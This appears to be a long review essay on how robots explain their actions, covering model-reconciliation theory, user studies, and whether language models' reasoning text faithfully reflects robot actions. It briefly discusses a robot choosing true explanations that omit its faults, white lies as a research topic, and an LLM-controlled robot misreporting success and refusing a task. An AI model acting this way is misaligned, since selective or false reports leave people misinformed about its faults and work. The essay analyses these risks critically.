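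In the first round, everyone resolved the failures to pick something up, whatever Baxter told them, probably because they could see what was wrong. When an object was too heavy to carry, 9 of 11 people succeeded with the low level, 6 of 11 with the medium level and 32 of 33 with the high level. The difference between medium and high was statistically significant. When Baxter couldn't reach the right shelf, only 2 of 11 succeeded with the low level and 20 of 33 with the high level. Many of the others may have put the object on the wrong shelf. The high-level request referred to the location "out of my reach", so it may have helped by telling people where to put the object rather than by giving a fuller reason. Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the levels, so a robot using them as feedback would have learned little.

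Khanna and colleagues also gradually reduced the detail of explanations over four rounds for some participants. By the third round, people who had started with full explanations did about as well with short ones as people who still received full ones, though with 11 people in each group, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. When one group got no spoken explanation in the fourth round, its performance dropped. Starting with a full explanation and then shortening it still seems a sensible default for a recurring problem, provided the robot doesn't stop explaining altogether.

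A robot can also choose the level of detail based on the person's question. *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (2018) starts from the plans that a person thinks the robot should have followed, and adds only enough detail to rule them out. In its example, a rover can collect a rock sample only if its battery is above 75%. Someone who wonders why it didn't collect one needs to hear about the battery, but not about everything else they don't know about the rover. The robot can stop explaining once it has ruled out the person's alternatives, as long as it knows what they are.

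## What the listener already believes and wants to know

A robot that knows what a person believes about it can work out which plan they expected. Suppose someone thinks a robot called Baxter can hold a block in each hand, and asks why it put the blue block down before picking up the orange one. They need to hear that Baxter's rules treat it as having only one hand. Telling them that the orange block was below the blue block doesn't help, because they can see that.

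In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) base a theory of explanation on differences between what a robot and a person believe. They call an explanation that draws only on the robot's own knowledge a "soliloquy". They argue that people need an explanation when the robot's plan isn't the best one given their own beliefs, so the robot should correct those beliefs, a process they call *model reconciliation*.

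### The smallest correction that makes the plan look right

A planning model consists of an initial state, a goal, and a set of actions with their costs, preconditions and effects. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the person's picture of it. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if π doesn't reach the goal there, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan. The robot has a plan that is optimal in its own model:

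C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R).

The plan needs explaining if it isn't optimal in the person's model, so that C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H). A *complete* explanation is a set of changes that turns M_H into a new model M′ in which the plan is optimal:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′).

Each change adds or removes one item, such as a precondition, and must agree with the robot's model. The smallest set of changes that works is a *minimally complete explanation*.

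Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a mobile robot that may topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. Fetch has to move a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The person expects the same plan without the tucking, because they don't know three facts:

- The tuck rule: Fetch must tuck in its arm before it drives.
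- The torso rule: Fetch must lower its torso before it drives.
- The tucking effect: when Fetch tucks in its arm, its torso goes down too.

Fetch can also lower its torso as a separate action. With three missing facts, there are eight things the robot could say:

| Facts the robot mentions | What the person now expects between picking up and driving | Does Fetch's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
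| None | Nothing | No, it has an unnecessary action |
| Tuck rule | Tuck the arm | Yes |
| Torso rule | Lower the torso | No, the torso still seems to be up |
| Tucking effect | Nothing | No, it has an unnecessary action |
| Tuck rule and torso rule | Tuck the arm and lower the torso | No, the torso still seems to be up |
| Tuck rule and tucking effect | Tuck the arm | Yes |
| Torso rule and tucking effect | Tuck the arm or lower the torso | Yes, tied with another plan |
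| All three | Tuck the arm | Yes |

The tuck rule alone is the minimally complete explanation. The software finds it by starting from the person's model and trying single changes, then pairs, and so on. For each new model, it runs a planner and checks whether any plan is better than the robot's. It saves time by first trying changes to actions that appear in the robot's plan or in the plan the person would expect.

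This explanation can stop working if the person learns more. Someone who knows the tuck rule and then hears about the torso rule will think that Fetch forgot to lower its torso. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a *minimally monotonic explanation*, the shortest one that still works whatever other facts the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, it consists of two facts, the tucking effect and either of the rules. The search starts from the robot's model and removes facts until the plan no longer looks optimal.

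In tests on four blocks-world problems with ten differences between the models, minimally complete explanations needed two or three changes and monotonic ones needed three to five. In a delivery domain with five differences, both kinds needed four or five, so there was little to leave out. Finding a minimally complete explanation for one blocks-world problem took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The number of possible models doubles with each added difference, so a faster computer would help only a little.

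*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) points out that several explanations may tie for the shortest. The theory treats them as equally good, but *Towards understanding user preferences for explanation types* (2019) reports that people prefer explanations about the effects of actions.

### Trying it with people

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues tested the theory in a 2019 paper with the same main title, using maps of a building damaged in a disaster. A robot inside has an up-to-date map, while its human commander has the old one, which doesn't show which paths rubble has blocked and which have opened up.

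In the first study, 22 people played the robot, and each explained 12 routes to a teammate by marking changes on the teammate's map. The 12 people who only had to show that the route was correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. The 10 who also had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations. So people can give such explanations, but tend to only when they have to be brief. The researchers had shown everyone how to mark the map, so we can't tell whether people would have explained routes this way unprompted. Some participants also compared the route with a particular alternative or discussed its cost.

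In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal or just workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer and lost 20 for a wrong one, and asking for an explanation took 5 points off their score. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the route correctly. They could also usually tell when an explanation showed that a route would work but not that it was the best.

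The theory was less successful at predicting when people would ask for an explanation. Participants didn't ask in about 40% of the cases where the robot's route was not the best one on their map. The point deduction for asking was too small to explain this. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking was worthwhile if it raised the chance of being right by just over seven percentage points. The researchers suspect that people had trouble working out the best route, whereas the theory assumes that they plan as well as the robot does. Participants also asked in about a third of the cases where the route was the best on their map. The 400-point penalty for approving an impossible route probably encouraged this caution.

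### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

The experimenters drew both maps, so the robot knew exactly what the commander believed, but a robot in a kitchen has to guess what a person believes. Sreedharan, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2021), in *Foundations of Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, stress that M_H is only the robot's approximation of what the person thinks. If the approximation is wrong, the robot may correct a mistake the person never made and miss the one that prompted the question.

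A robot that is unsure what a person believes can consider several possible models of the person and look for an explanation that works for all of them, though the person may then hear things they already know. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) lets the robot's model of the person be probabilistic, since a guess that allows for uncertainty is less likely to be wrong. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), software learns from people's feedback on a robot's actions to predict what effect an explanation would have, without trying to reconstruct the person's beliefs. This requires training in advance.

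The robot can also find out what the person believes by talking to them. Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, describe such a dialogue in answer set programming. Block a is on block b, and the goal is to have b on a. The robot plans four actions: lift a off b, put it down, pick up b, and put it on a. The person says the robot only needs to put b on a. The robot replies that it has to be holding b first. The person then suggests picking up b and putting it on a, and the robot replies that it can't pick up b while something is on top of it. The person now agrees with the robot's plan.

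The person's suggestions are a natural way to find the source of a disagreement, because each one shows the robot what the person is missing. This method depends on the person being truthful, understanding the robot perfectly and using the same basic terms as the robot. In Ho and Tran's system, a program played the person. A real person might offer only a vague objection, such as "that seems like a lot of steps".

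Krarup and colleagues avoid the problem by having the robot try out the alternative the person asks about. The robot doesn't need to know why the person prefers that alternative, but it can't correct a mistaken belief unless the person's questions bring it up.

A robot may need only a much simpler model of the listener to decide when to explain. For each of the robot's actions, Wang, Calandra and Klös give it a list of what a particular person expects it to do next. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it. If the lists start empty, the robot explains everything once and doesn't repeat itself. The method assumes that one explanation is enough, but an action that has become routine may later surprise the person for a different reason.

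### A separate set of beliefs for Mary

Sridharan's group has combined models of particular people with the kind of reasoning Baxter uses. *Non-monotonic Logical Reasoning and Theory of Mind for Transparency in HRI*, by Jakubczak, Sridharan and Mansouri, describes a simulated robot that keeps a logic program for each person it helps, in addition to its own. (*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to oneself and others.) Each person's program contains a history and the knowledge the person is presumed to have, including defaults such as where books usually are. The program's answer set is the robot's estimate of what the person believes.

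In their example, Mary asks the robot to bring her cookbook, which is usually in a box in the kitchen. The robot finds a crossword puzzle in the box and eventually finds the cookbook in the living room. Mary asks why it went there. The robot answers in four stages:

1. It collects the objects and places that matter to the question and the goal: itself, the cookbook and all the rooms.
2. It solves Mary's program and compares her beliefs with its own. She thinks the cookbook is in the kitchen, and the robot believes it is in the living room.
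3. It keeps only what this disagreement involves, so the bedroom drops out.
4. It looks through its history and Mary's presumed beliefs for statements about the remaining items.

It then tells Mary that it found the cookbook in the living room, perhaps because someone had moved it there from the kitchen. If she asks what was in the box instead, the same procedure selects the crossword puzzle.

The first answer corrects Mary's belief but doesn't quite give the reason she asked for. The robot went to the living room because the cookbook wasn't in the box and it had to look elsewhere. It found the cookbook only after it got there. Comparing its beliefs with Mary's is a good way for the robot to find out what she doesn't know, but it also has to check which of those facts it knew when it made the decision. Belief tracing at the step when it left the kitchen could provide that check.

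Jakubczak and colleagues show these two simulated conversations and leave tests with people to future work. They also give the robot its model of Mary, rather than having it learn one.

Bauer and colleagues argued in December 2025 that researchers should judge robots with a theory of mind by the standards of explainable AI, since both are supposed to help people understand a machine. By their seven criteria, an explanation should be brief, believable, available for every relevant case, faithful, stable when the input changes slightly, consistent across similar cases, and practical to compute. The studies they reviewed didn't test faithfulness or report how often the interactions succeeded and failed.

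The argument seems right, although Bauer and colleagues apply some of the criteria crudely. They count a study as having evaluated stability and consistency if it had at least 100 participants, but a large sample doesn't show that a robot gives the same answer twice. The robot that helps Mary would be unusually easy to judge properly, because a researcher could change one of the beliefs it presumes she has, see how its answer changes, and check each version against its program.

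### What people ask a robot

*What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people. Each participant saw several household scenes from a set of 15 short videos and seven written reports of robots cooking, folding clothes or tidying up. After each scene, participants wrote questions the robot should be able to answer and rated each question's importance from 1 to 5.

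Mota and Sridharan's system answers four types of question: what the plan was, why the robot took an action, why it didn't take another, and why it holds a belief. The right-hand column compares these with the 12 kinds of question in the dataset:

| What the question is about | Share | Do the four types cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | Partly: it can list its actions, but not a cooking temperature |
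| What it can do | 12.6% | No |
| How well the task went | 10.7% | No |
| Why it did or didn't do something | 9.8% | Yes |
| The state of the home and objects in it | 8.1% | No, though the answer set contains some of the facts |
| Time | 6.5% | No: the program counts steps, not minutes |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | Partly: it can name a rule or an observation, but not explain its vision software |
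| Its understanding, opinions or feelings | 6.2% | No |
| What could go wrong | 6.1% | No |
| How it made a decision | 5.4% | Partly |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | Partly, if it describes a plan it hasn't finished |
| How it works | 2.7% | No |

The four types cover less than half of the questions, even if we count every partly covered kind as fully covered. Only 28% of the why-questions named an alternative.

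People gave the highest importance ratings to questions about what could go wrong, such as what the robot would do if it dropped something. These averaged 4.01, after adjustment for differences between participants and scenes. Why-questions had the second-lowest average, 3.58. Every kind of question averaged at least 3.5, so people still thought why-questions mattered.

A robot that plans with rules could answer some of these what-if questions by adding the imagined problem to its initial state and planning again, as long as its axioms cover that problem. It could also use its list of actions and their executability conditions to say what it can and can't do. Jakubczak and colleagues say their system can handle many kinds of questions, including "when", "how" and "where", but their examples cover only "why" and "what".

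The dataset probably understates people's interest in reasons, because most scenes showed robots doing their jobs successfully and participants watched briefly rather than working with a robot for weeks. Questions about execution details made up 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, because viewers could already see much of what the robot did. People with little experience of robots asked for such details more often than experienced people (23.3% against 15.7%). One researcher sorted all the questions, and a second agreed on 79% of a sample of 96.

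### When people want a reason

In an earlier study, *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of seven kinds of situation, from normal success to errors and tasks the robot couldn't do. Participants rated possible responses, including an apology, a request for help and an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did. That explanation was one of the two highest-rated responses in every situation except normal success. This fits the later dataset fairly well, in that people can have little use for a reason while the robot is folding shirts correctly but want one when it drops them.

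In a survey by Wang, Calandra and Klös, 33 participants read about unexpected robot behaviour in a kitchen, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting any cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. Participants rated explanations that gave the relevant circumstances as the most useful, at 4.38 out of 5. Explanations that gave only an action or a general goal scored about 1.5 and 1.6, so a robot that says "I am cleaning the kitchen" is telling people what they already know.

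People seem to want an explanation when a robot fails, even if it gives other signals. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched a Baxter robot fail to hand over a cup slightly out of its reach. The researchers varied how it moved and whether it shook its head. People wanted an explanation in every version, but not always of the same thing. They wanted to know why Baxter had disobeyed when it shook its head without moving its arm, and asked about its earlier behaviour when it did nothing.

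People's expectations of a robot may also affect how they receive its explanations. *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment* (2025) used videos to raise or lower people's expectations before showing them a robot failing. Explanations improved opinions of one robot, Furhat, especially among people who expected less of it, but made little difference for another, Pepper.

In 2024, Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant link between the robot responses people preferred and traits such as their general attitude to robots. Designers might therefore do better to focus first on having robots explain failures and surprises, and only then on building a detailed profile of each user.

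### Agreement without understanding

Model reconciliation lets the robot stop explaining as soon as its plan looks optimal to the person, even if the person is still wrong about other things. In Ho and Tran's dialogue, the person agrees with the four-step plan but still doesn't know that the robot can lift one block off another only if the first is directly on the second. The robot cannot detect this mistake, because the person's best plan is now the same length as its own. The mistake appears in a later task, where block a is on b and b is on c, and the person suggests lifting a off c.

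Fetch's shortest explanation has a similar gap, with worse consequences. Someone told only that Fetch must tuck in its arm might raise its torso again before driving it, and the robot could fall over. A monotonic explanation is safer but covers only the plan in question, so the person may still not understand the robot well enough to make a different plan.

Choosing which reasons to give also lets a robot make itself look good without saying anything false. Suppose a delivery robot takes the long corridor because the short one is crowded and because a faulty sensor makes narrow spaces unsafe for it. Either fact alone would make the long route look optimal, so each is a minimally complete explanation. If the robot mentions only the crowd, its answer is true and faithful, but it leaves out the fault. The person accepts the answer and sends the robot down the short corridor the next time it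 is empty. A designer who picks whichever explanation people find most convincing may end up with a robot that rarely mentions its faults.

Chakraborti and colleagues forbid outright falsehoods by requiring every change an explanation makes to the person's model to agree with the robot's model. Without this requirement, they note, the planner could deceive the person with explanations it "knows are not true." They acknowledge the ethical concerns but also call white lies an interesting research topic.

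Even an honest robot can persuade someone of something false, because its own model may be wrong. If a person has glued the can to the cube and the robot hasn't noticed, reconciliation would lead the robot to talk the person out of a correct belief about the tower. Sreedharan and colleagues accept that the robot's model may need correcting, but leave that correction to a wider dialogue. A robot with readable rules could add the person's objection as a new fact or axiom and plan again.

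The commander study can't show how common such misplaced agreement is, because it tested whether people recognised an optimal route, which the explanations were designed to show, and not what they believed about the rest of the building. A harder test would be to have the same people plan a route to a new destination after receiving the explanation.

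## Fluent wording and faithful content

After a robot has chosen what to tell a person, it still has to put the information into words. Baxter inserts literals from its answer set into sentence templates. The sentences are faithful to its reasoning, but they sound stiff and get very long when there is a lot to report. A large language model (LLM) writes more naturally and can handle questions that no programmer foresaw, but it may give a reason that played no part in the robot's decision.

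This risk depends on how much of the answer the LLM produces. It can reword an answer the robot's logic has already derived, or compose the answer itself from the robot's logs and memories. In some newer robots, a single network produces both the words and the movements.

### Rewording an answer that logic has derived

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to reword a robot's comparisons of its own past work. A robot arm and a person inspected trays of 12 solid-state drive cases, and the robot left any case it was unsure about to the person. The researchers recorded 18 runs with one person, varying the robot's confidence threshold and the order in which the person worked. For each run, the robot stored the number of inspections, the total time and the number of times it had been unsure.

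The robot also worked out which runs were typical. For each of the three properties, it found the narrowest range that contained at least 68% of the values, or 13 of the 18. It counted a run as typical only if all three values fell inside these ranges, so a run could be atypical just because it was unusually fast.

Comparing every run with every other gives 18 × 17 / 2 = 153 pairs. ACXON, the algorithm that compared the plans for fetching tea and cola, described each pair at three levels of detail. The LLM then received each description, with instructions to make it shorter, use easier language and keep the meaning. The averages were:

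| Level of detail | Words: ACXON → LLM | Readability: ACXON → LLM | Similarity of the two texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 → 19 | 87 → 86 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 742 → 105 | 68 → 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 → 132 | 48 → 85 | 0.79 |

A higher readability score means an easier text, but the score depends only on word and sentence length. The biggest practical gain from the LLM's version is shorter listening time. At 150 words per minute, the most detailed description takes about 12 minutes to hear in ACXON's version and less than a minute in the LLM's.

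Some of this shortening loses no information, because ACXON's explanations are repetitive. They first state that a plan has a duration, then give the figure in a later sentence. But the instructions didn't specify which facts matter most, so whenever the LLM drops a fact, it also selects the explanation's content. A prompt for an even shorter version cut the most detailed explanations from about 121 words to 61. The readability scores barely changed, but they don't measure whether a person would need the missing facts.

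The similarity score is meant to show that the meaning survived. It counts how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring very common words, and treats the counts as two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ *aᵢ*² × √Σ *bᵢ*²).

It is 1 if the words occur in the same proportions and 0 if the texts have no counted words in common. Suppose the original sentence is "Bringing tea is cheaper than bringing cola", and the software ignores "is", "less" and "than":

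| New sentence | Same meaning? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing cola is cheaper than bringing tea. | No, it is reversed | 1.00 |
| Bringing tea costs less than bringing cola. | Yes | 6/7 ≈ 0.86 |

The false sentence scores higher than the true one, with a perfect score. An LLM could also swap the durations of two plans without changing the score. Lists of common words often include "not", so the measure may miss a negation too. An average of 0.8 is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were accurate, but it isn't evidence of errors either.

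The researchers read through the explanations for anything unexpected and found one very bad case. ACXON's text for that pair had 4,876 words. The LLM cut it to 941 but listed nearly every difference one by one, and the readability score fell from −18 to −147. Nobody outside the project rated the texts. The researchers chose a fairly small LLM, partly because it runs on a single graphics card, so a larger model might well do better. Each explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds to generate, which would be a long pause in a conversation.

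ACXON's text consists of separate statements from the robot's knowledge base, which makes a better check possible. A second program could turn each of the LLM's sentences back into such a statement and look it up. If a statement were missing from the knowledge base or reversed, the robot could use the template instead. This would catch invented facts but not omitted ones, so the programmer would also have to mark the facts that every answer must include.

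### Composing an answer from logs and memories

Many robots have no logical derivation for an LLM to reword. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes three kinds of material that researchers give the LLM instead. One is the robot's behaviour tree, a diagram that arranges its actions under goals and subgoals. Another is selected passages from its logs, since a full log may be too long for the LLM to read. The third is an *episodic memory*, a record of key events in the robot's past.

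The LLM now has to find the reason as well as word it. If a log shows that the gripper opened just before a cup fell, the LLM may reasonably connect the two events. But if the log doesn't record why the gripper opened, any reason the LLM gives for that is a guess, and it may sound as certain as the rest of the answer.

*HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by giving different parts of the robot their own explainers. One explainer might use an LLM and another a causal model, and a selector sends each question to the most suitable one. The researchers tested the system on a TIAGo robot doing assistive tasks in a home, using 180 combinations of situation and question. It was significantly better at identifying root causes and leaving out incorrect information than systems that handled the whole robot at once or combined all the explainers' answers. It was also faster.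 This design suits a robot like Baxter, whose planner can give reasons that its vision software and motion planner cannot.

A robot that works for months also has to decide what to remember. In *Learning to Forget*, Bärmann, Plewnia and colleagues (2026) built a tree-structured memory for the humanoid robot ARMAR-7. Snapshots of what the robot perceived are at the bottom, with summaries of events, goals and longer periods above them. When someone asks a question, an LLM starts near the top and opens branches until it finds the answer.

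Each item in the tree has an expiry time, for example 15 minutes for a raw observation and a day for the summary of a goal. When an item expires, an LLM gives it a relevance score, α, and the robot extends its life:

new expiry time = old expiry time + α × default lifetime.

If the new time has also passed, the robot deletes the item's contents and leaves a marker that it has forgotten something from that period. The LLM judges relevance by rules in plain English, which it revises when people complain. If someone asks where their keys are and the robot has forgotten, they can tell it to always remember where valuable things are.

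Bärmann and colleagues tested this with simulated household tasks and 20.5 hours of recordings from ARMAR-7. They asked about an event after its details were due to expire, told the robot to remember such things, and later asked about a similar event. The system cut memory size by 45% and was 70% more accurate in the second round than in the first. But the first round was hard by design, because the robot had probably already forgotten the answer. In that round, the versions that forgot things scored roughly half as well as a comparable version that kept everything.

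Most of the remaining failures were retrieval errors, in which the LLM didn't find an answer that was in the memory. The robot may then give a wrong or incomplete answer even though its records are correct. For the simulated tasks, the questions were about what the robot had seen and done, so they tested its recall more than its ability to explain its reasons. The system also ran live on ARMAR-7 for several weeks. New events took 47 seconds on average to enter the memory and 7.2 minutes at worst, so the system is unsuitable for asking why the robot has just stopped.

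A robot's memory can contain errors before anyone asks it a question. Bärmann and colleagues warn that if the robot misrecognises an object, the mistake may spread to higher-level summaries in its memory. In *From Language to Action* (2026), an LLM controls a robot and labels each memory by whether it believes the robot succeeded. The LLM sometimes hallucinates a success, and in some cases it refused a task because it believed the task was already done. If someone asked this robot why it hadn't cleared the table, "I have already cleared it" would faithfully report the belief behind its refusal and still be false. A robot can guard against this by storing evidence of success, such as a camera image of the empty table, alongside the LLM's judgement.

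### One network for words and actions

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some of these models also write text before they act, such as "The gripper is above the pot, so I will grasp it." This text seems useful for explaining the robot's decisions because it reads like the robot's reasoning.

Wulff and colleagues trained a model of this kind in 2025 for a robot arm that pushes objects across a board. It outputs a sentence describing the next step and special symbols that stand for small movements. The researchers compared its movements with an expert's, scoring 1 when the two pointed in the same direction and 0 when they were at right angles. After extra training on questions about robot scenes, the model scored 0.16 when it produced both words and movements and 0.01 when it produced movements alone. They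 conclude that producing the sentence can improve the movements. But 0.16 is close to zero, so even the better version mostly failed to match the expert's directions.

They also point out that nothing guarantees the sentence matches the movement. The model learned both from examples, and it could learn to write a suitable sentence while moving the arm somewhere else. Their measures of language quality couldn't detect this, because they only compared the model's wording with a reference sentence. These measures even penalised the model for writing "move" where the reference had "place".

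To find out whether the text influences the action, researchers can change the text, leave the images alone and see whether the robot behaves differently. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, did this with the model from *DeepThinkVLA* (2025), which writes new reasoning before every ten steps of movement. They used ten simulated tasks that all take place in the same scene, so the images alone don't reveal which task the person wants. In some conditions, they replaced the names of objects with the names of others, so that "stove" might become "cream cheese box":

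| Instruction | Reasoning text | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | What the model writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

Each figure comes from 600 attempts. When the instruction was wrong, correct reasoning let the robot succeed in many attempts that would otherwise have failed, and success rates rose on all ten tasks. The text clearly influenced the robot's actions on these tasks. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more of the goal, swapping names in the reasoning lowered success rates by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Trinh and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a different model, in which corrections based on human feedback raised the success rate on the hardest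 tasks from 32% to 80%.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tested the same model and found that its reasoning influenced its actions much less. They trained a second network to detect when the reasoning was going wrong and steer it towards better wording. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69% to 90%, but the robot still completed about 78% of tasks. In another test, with 100 attempts per condition, the robot completed 86% of tasks with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences could be due to chance, and the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

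The text also predicted the gripper's movements poorly. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the arm might still have been approaching the object. But when the model wrote that it would let go, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened, so a person reaching out to catch the object would often not have received it.

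The two studies are easier to reconcile if the model uses the text mainly for information missing from the images. The images can't show which object a person wants, so naming an object in the text affects what the model does. The model can ignore text about whether the gripper is holding something, because the images often show this already. If the model works this way, this robot's text would explain which object it is reaching for better than it explains what its gripper is about to do.

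### Driving models

Tests of self-driving software have had equally mixed results. Karnik and colleagues also corrected the reasoning of a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the model was turning left on a yellow arrow but wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, the car slowed. In 300 difficult simulated clips, steering the model's written reasoning reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%.

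Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models, including Alpamayo 1.5, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They reversed a decision in the model's reasoning, such as "nudge left", and measured how far the planned path moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase, because a model may react to any change in wording. In Alpamayo 1.5, the largest effect was 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras. The researchers call this weak, but a fifth of the effect of such a drastic change could still matter on a road. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more to deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with dots than to reversing its meaning.

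The researchers also checked whether the unedited text matched the path. AutoVLA's path ended on the side named in the text in 187 of 202 scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's did so in 71 of 155, about as often as a coin toss would. The test may be unfair to small manoeuvres, since a car that nudges left on a road bending right still ends up on the right. Even so, a passenger could learn little from Alpamayo's statements about which side the car would end up on.

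AutoVLA's text thus described its direction well, but reversing the text's meaning had less effect than removing it. This can happen if the images and driving instructions shape both the text and the path. The text would then help a passenger predict the car's next move but might not give the reason for it. An explanation can predict the path accurately, and even influence it, without being faithful, because it may still leave out whatever affected the path most.

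The results can also vary between scenes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory reasons in one scene, and its path didn't change. One scene can't show how common this is, but it shows that a passenger couldn't always rely on the text.

### Acting first and explaining afterwards

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports by far the largest effect of changing the text. The study's driving model wrote its reasoning before choosing a direction. With the wrong reasoning, its score for these choices fell from 72% to 12%, and reversing only the direction words in its own reasoning had nearly the same effect. But when the model had to draw a path, the wrong reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres. The model may just repeat the text's conclusion when it chooses a direction, but it has to work out a path from the images.

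When Lin and colleagues then trained the model to decide first and explain afterwards, its score for choosing directions rose to 74.5%. In a separate test, a robot arm completed 69.2% of its tasks when it decided first, compared with 67.1% when it reasoned first and 62.0% when it had no training on reasoning. Wulff and colleagues also found that their model's movements were slightly more accurate when the model produced them before the sentence. Learning to give reasons seems to help a robot act well, even if it doesn't produce those reasons before acting.

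A robot that acts before writing its explanation performs a little better, but the explanation can't have caused the action. The explanation might still be accurate if it draws on the same internal calculations as the action, but researchers can't test this by changing the text. They would have to change something in the scene that the explanation mentions and check whether the action changes too. Until they do, the explanation could be a rationalisation.

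Rewarding a robot for completing its tasks doesn't solve the problem either. *DeepThinkVLA* argues that written reasoning helps only if training links it to success. Without this link, a model with reasoning lost 32.0 percentage points when conditions changed, about as much as a model without reasoning (31.6). Karnik and colleagues tested a version that did have this training, and its gripper's actions still often contradicted its text. A reward for success penalizes inaccurate text only when the inaccuracy makes the robot fail.

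### Does a robot still need written rules?

Baxter's explanations pass the test that these networks often fail, because its plan depends on the facts it cites. A person can also check a particular answer by finding the rule that connects the fact to the plan. Tests of a network over hundreds of scenes produce only an average, so a passenger can't use them to tell whether the sentence they just heard is true.

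Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues cite a more ambitious argument, that explanation requires semantics, which in turn requires an ontology. On this view, a system can't properly explain anything without an explicit and reliable account of what its terms mean. This seems too strong, since people explain themselves every day without a formal vocabulary. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that explicit terms and rules let someone else check an explanation.

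The main argument against written rules is that they cover too few situations. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) points out that language models have very broad knowledge, can estimate the effects of events that a robot never trained for, and accept instructions in any wording. Baxter's programmer had to write a rule just to connect "on" with "below". A robot that helped around a whole house would need a huge number of such rules. A missing rule can spoil the robot's plans as well as its explanations, so it may fail at the job even if its reasons can be checked.

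The work of writing rules is becoming a weaker objection to using them. Baxter can learn some axioms from experience, and Dodampegama and Sridharan's agents use a language model to help turn a person's remark into a new axiom. Someone still has to check the result, but checking a rule usually takes less work than writing it.

For some purposes, people may also not need a robot to state its reasons. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 online participants, who were not roboticists, real results from robots run by general-purpose networks. Participants trusted a robot more when its success rate on a task was higher. They also valued plain descriptions of how it might fail, such as picking up the wrong object. They wanted both the robot's record on similar tasks and its own estimate of its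 success rate on the new one. The study used real results as the estimates, so they were more accurate than a robot's own estimates might be.

This information would help someone decide whether to let a robot carry a vase, but not understand why it dropped the last one or which rule to change to prevent another drop. For that, a robot could combine the two approaches, with a logical planner choosing each action and a learned network carrying it out. The robot could then give a faithful reason for picking up the vase, though not for the way it moved its fingers. It would also have to check with its camera that the network had carried out the planned action, or it might explain an action that never took place.
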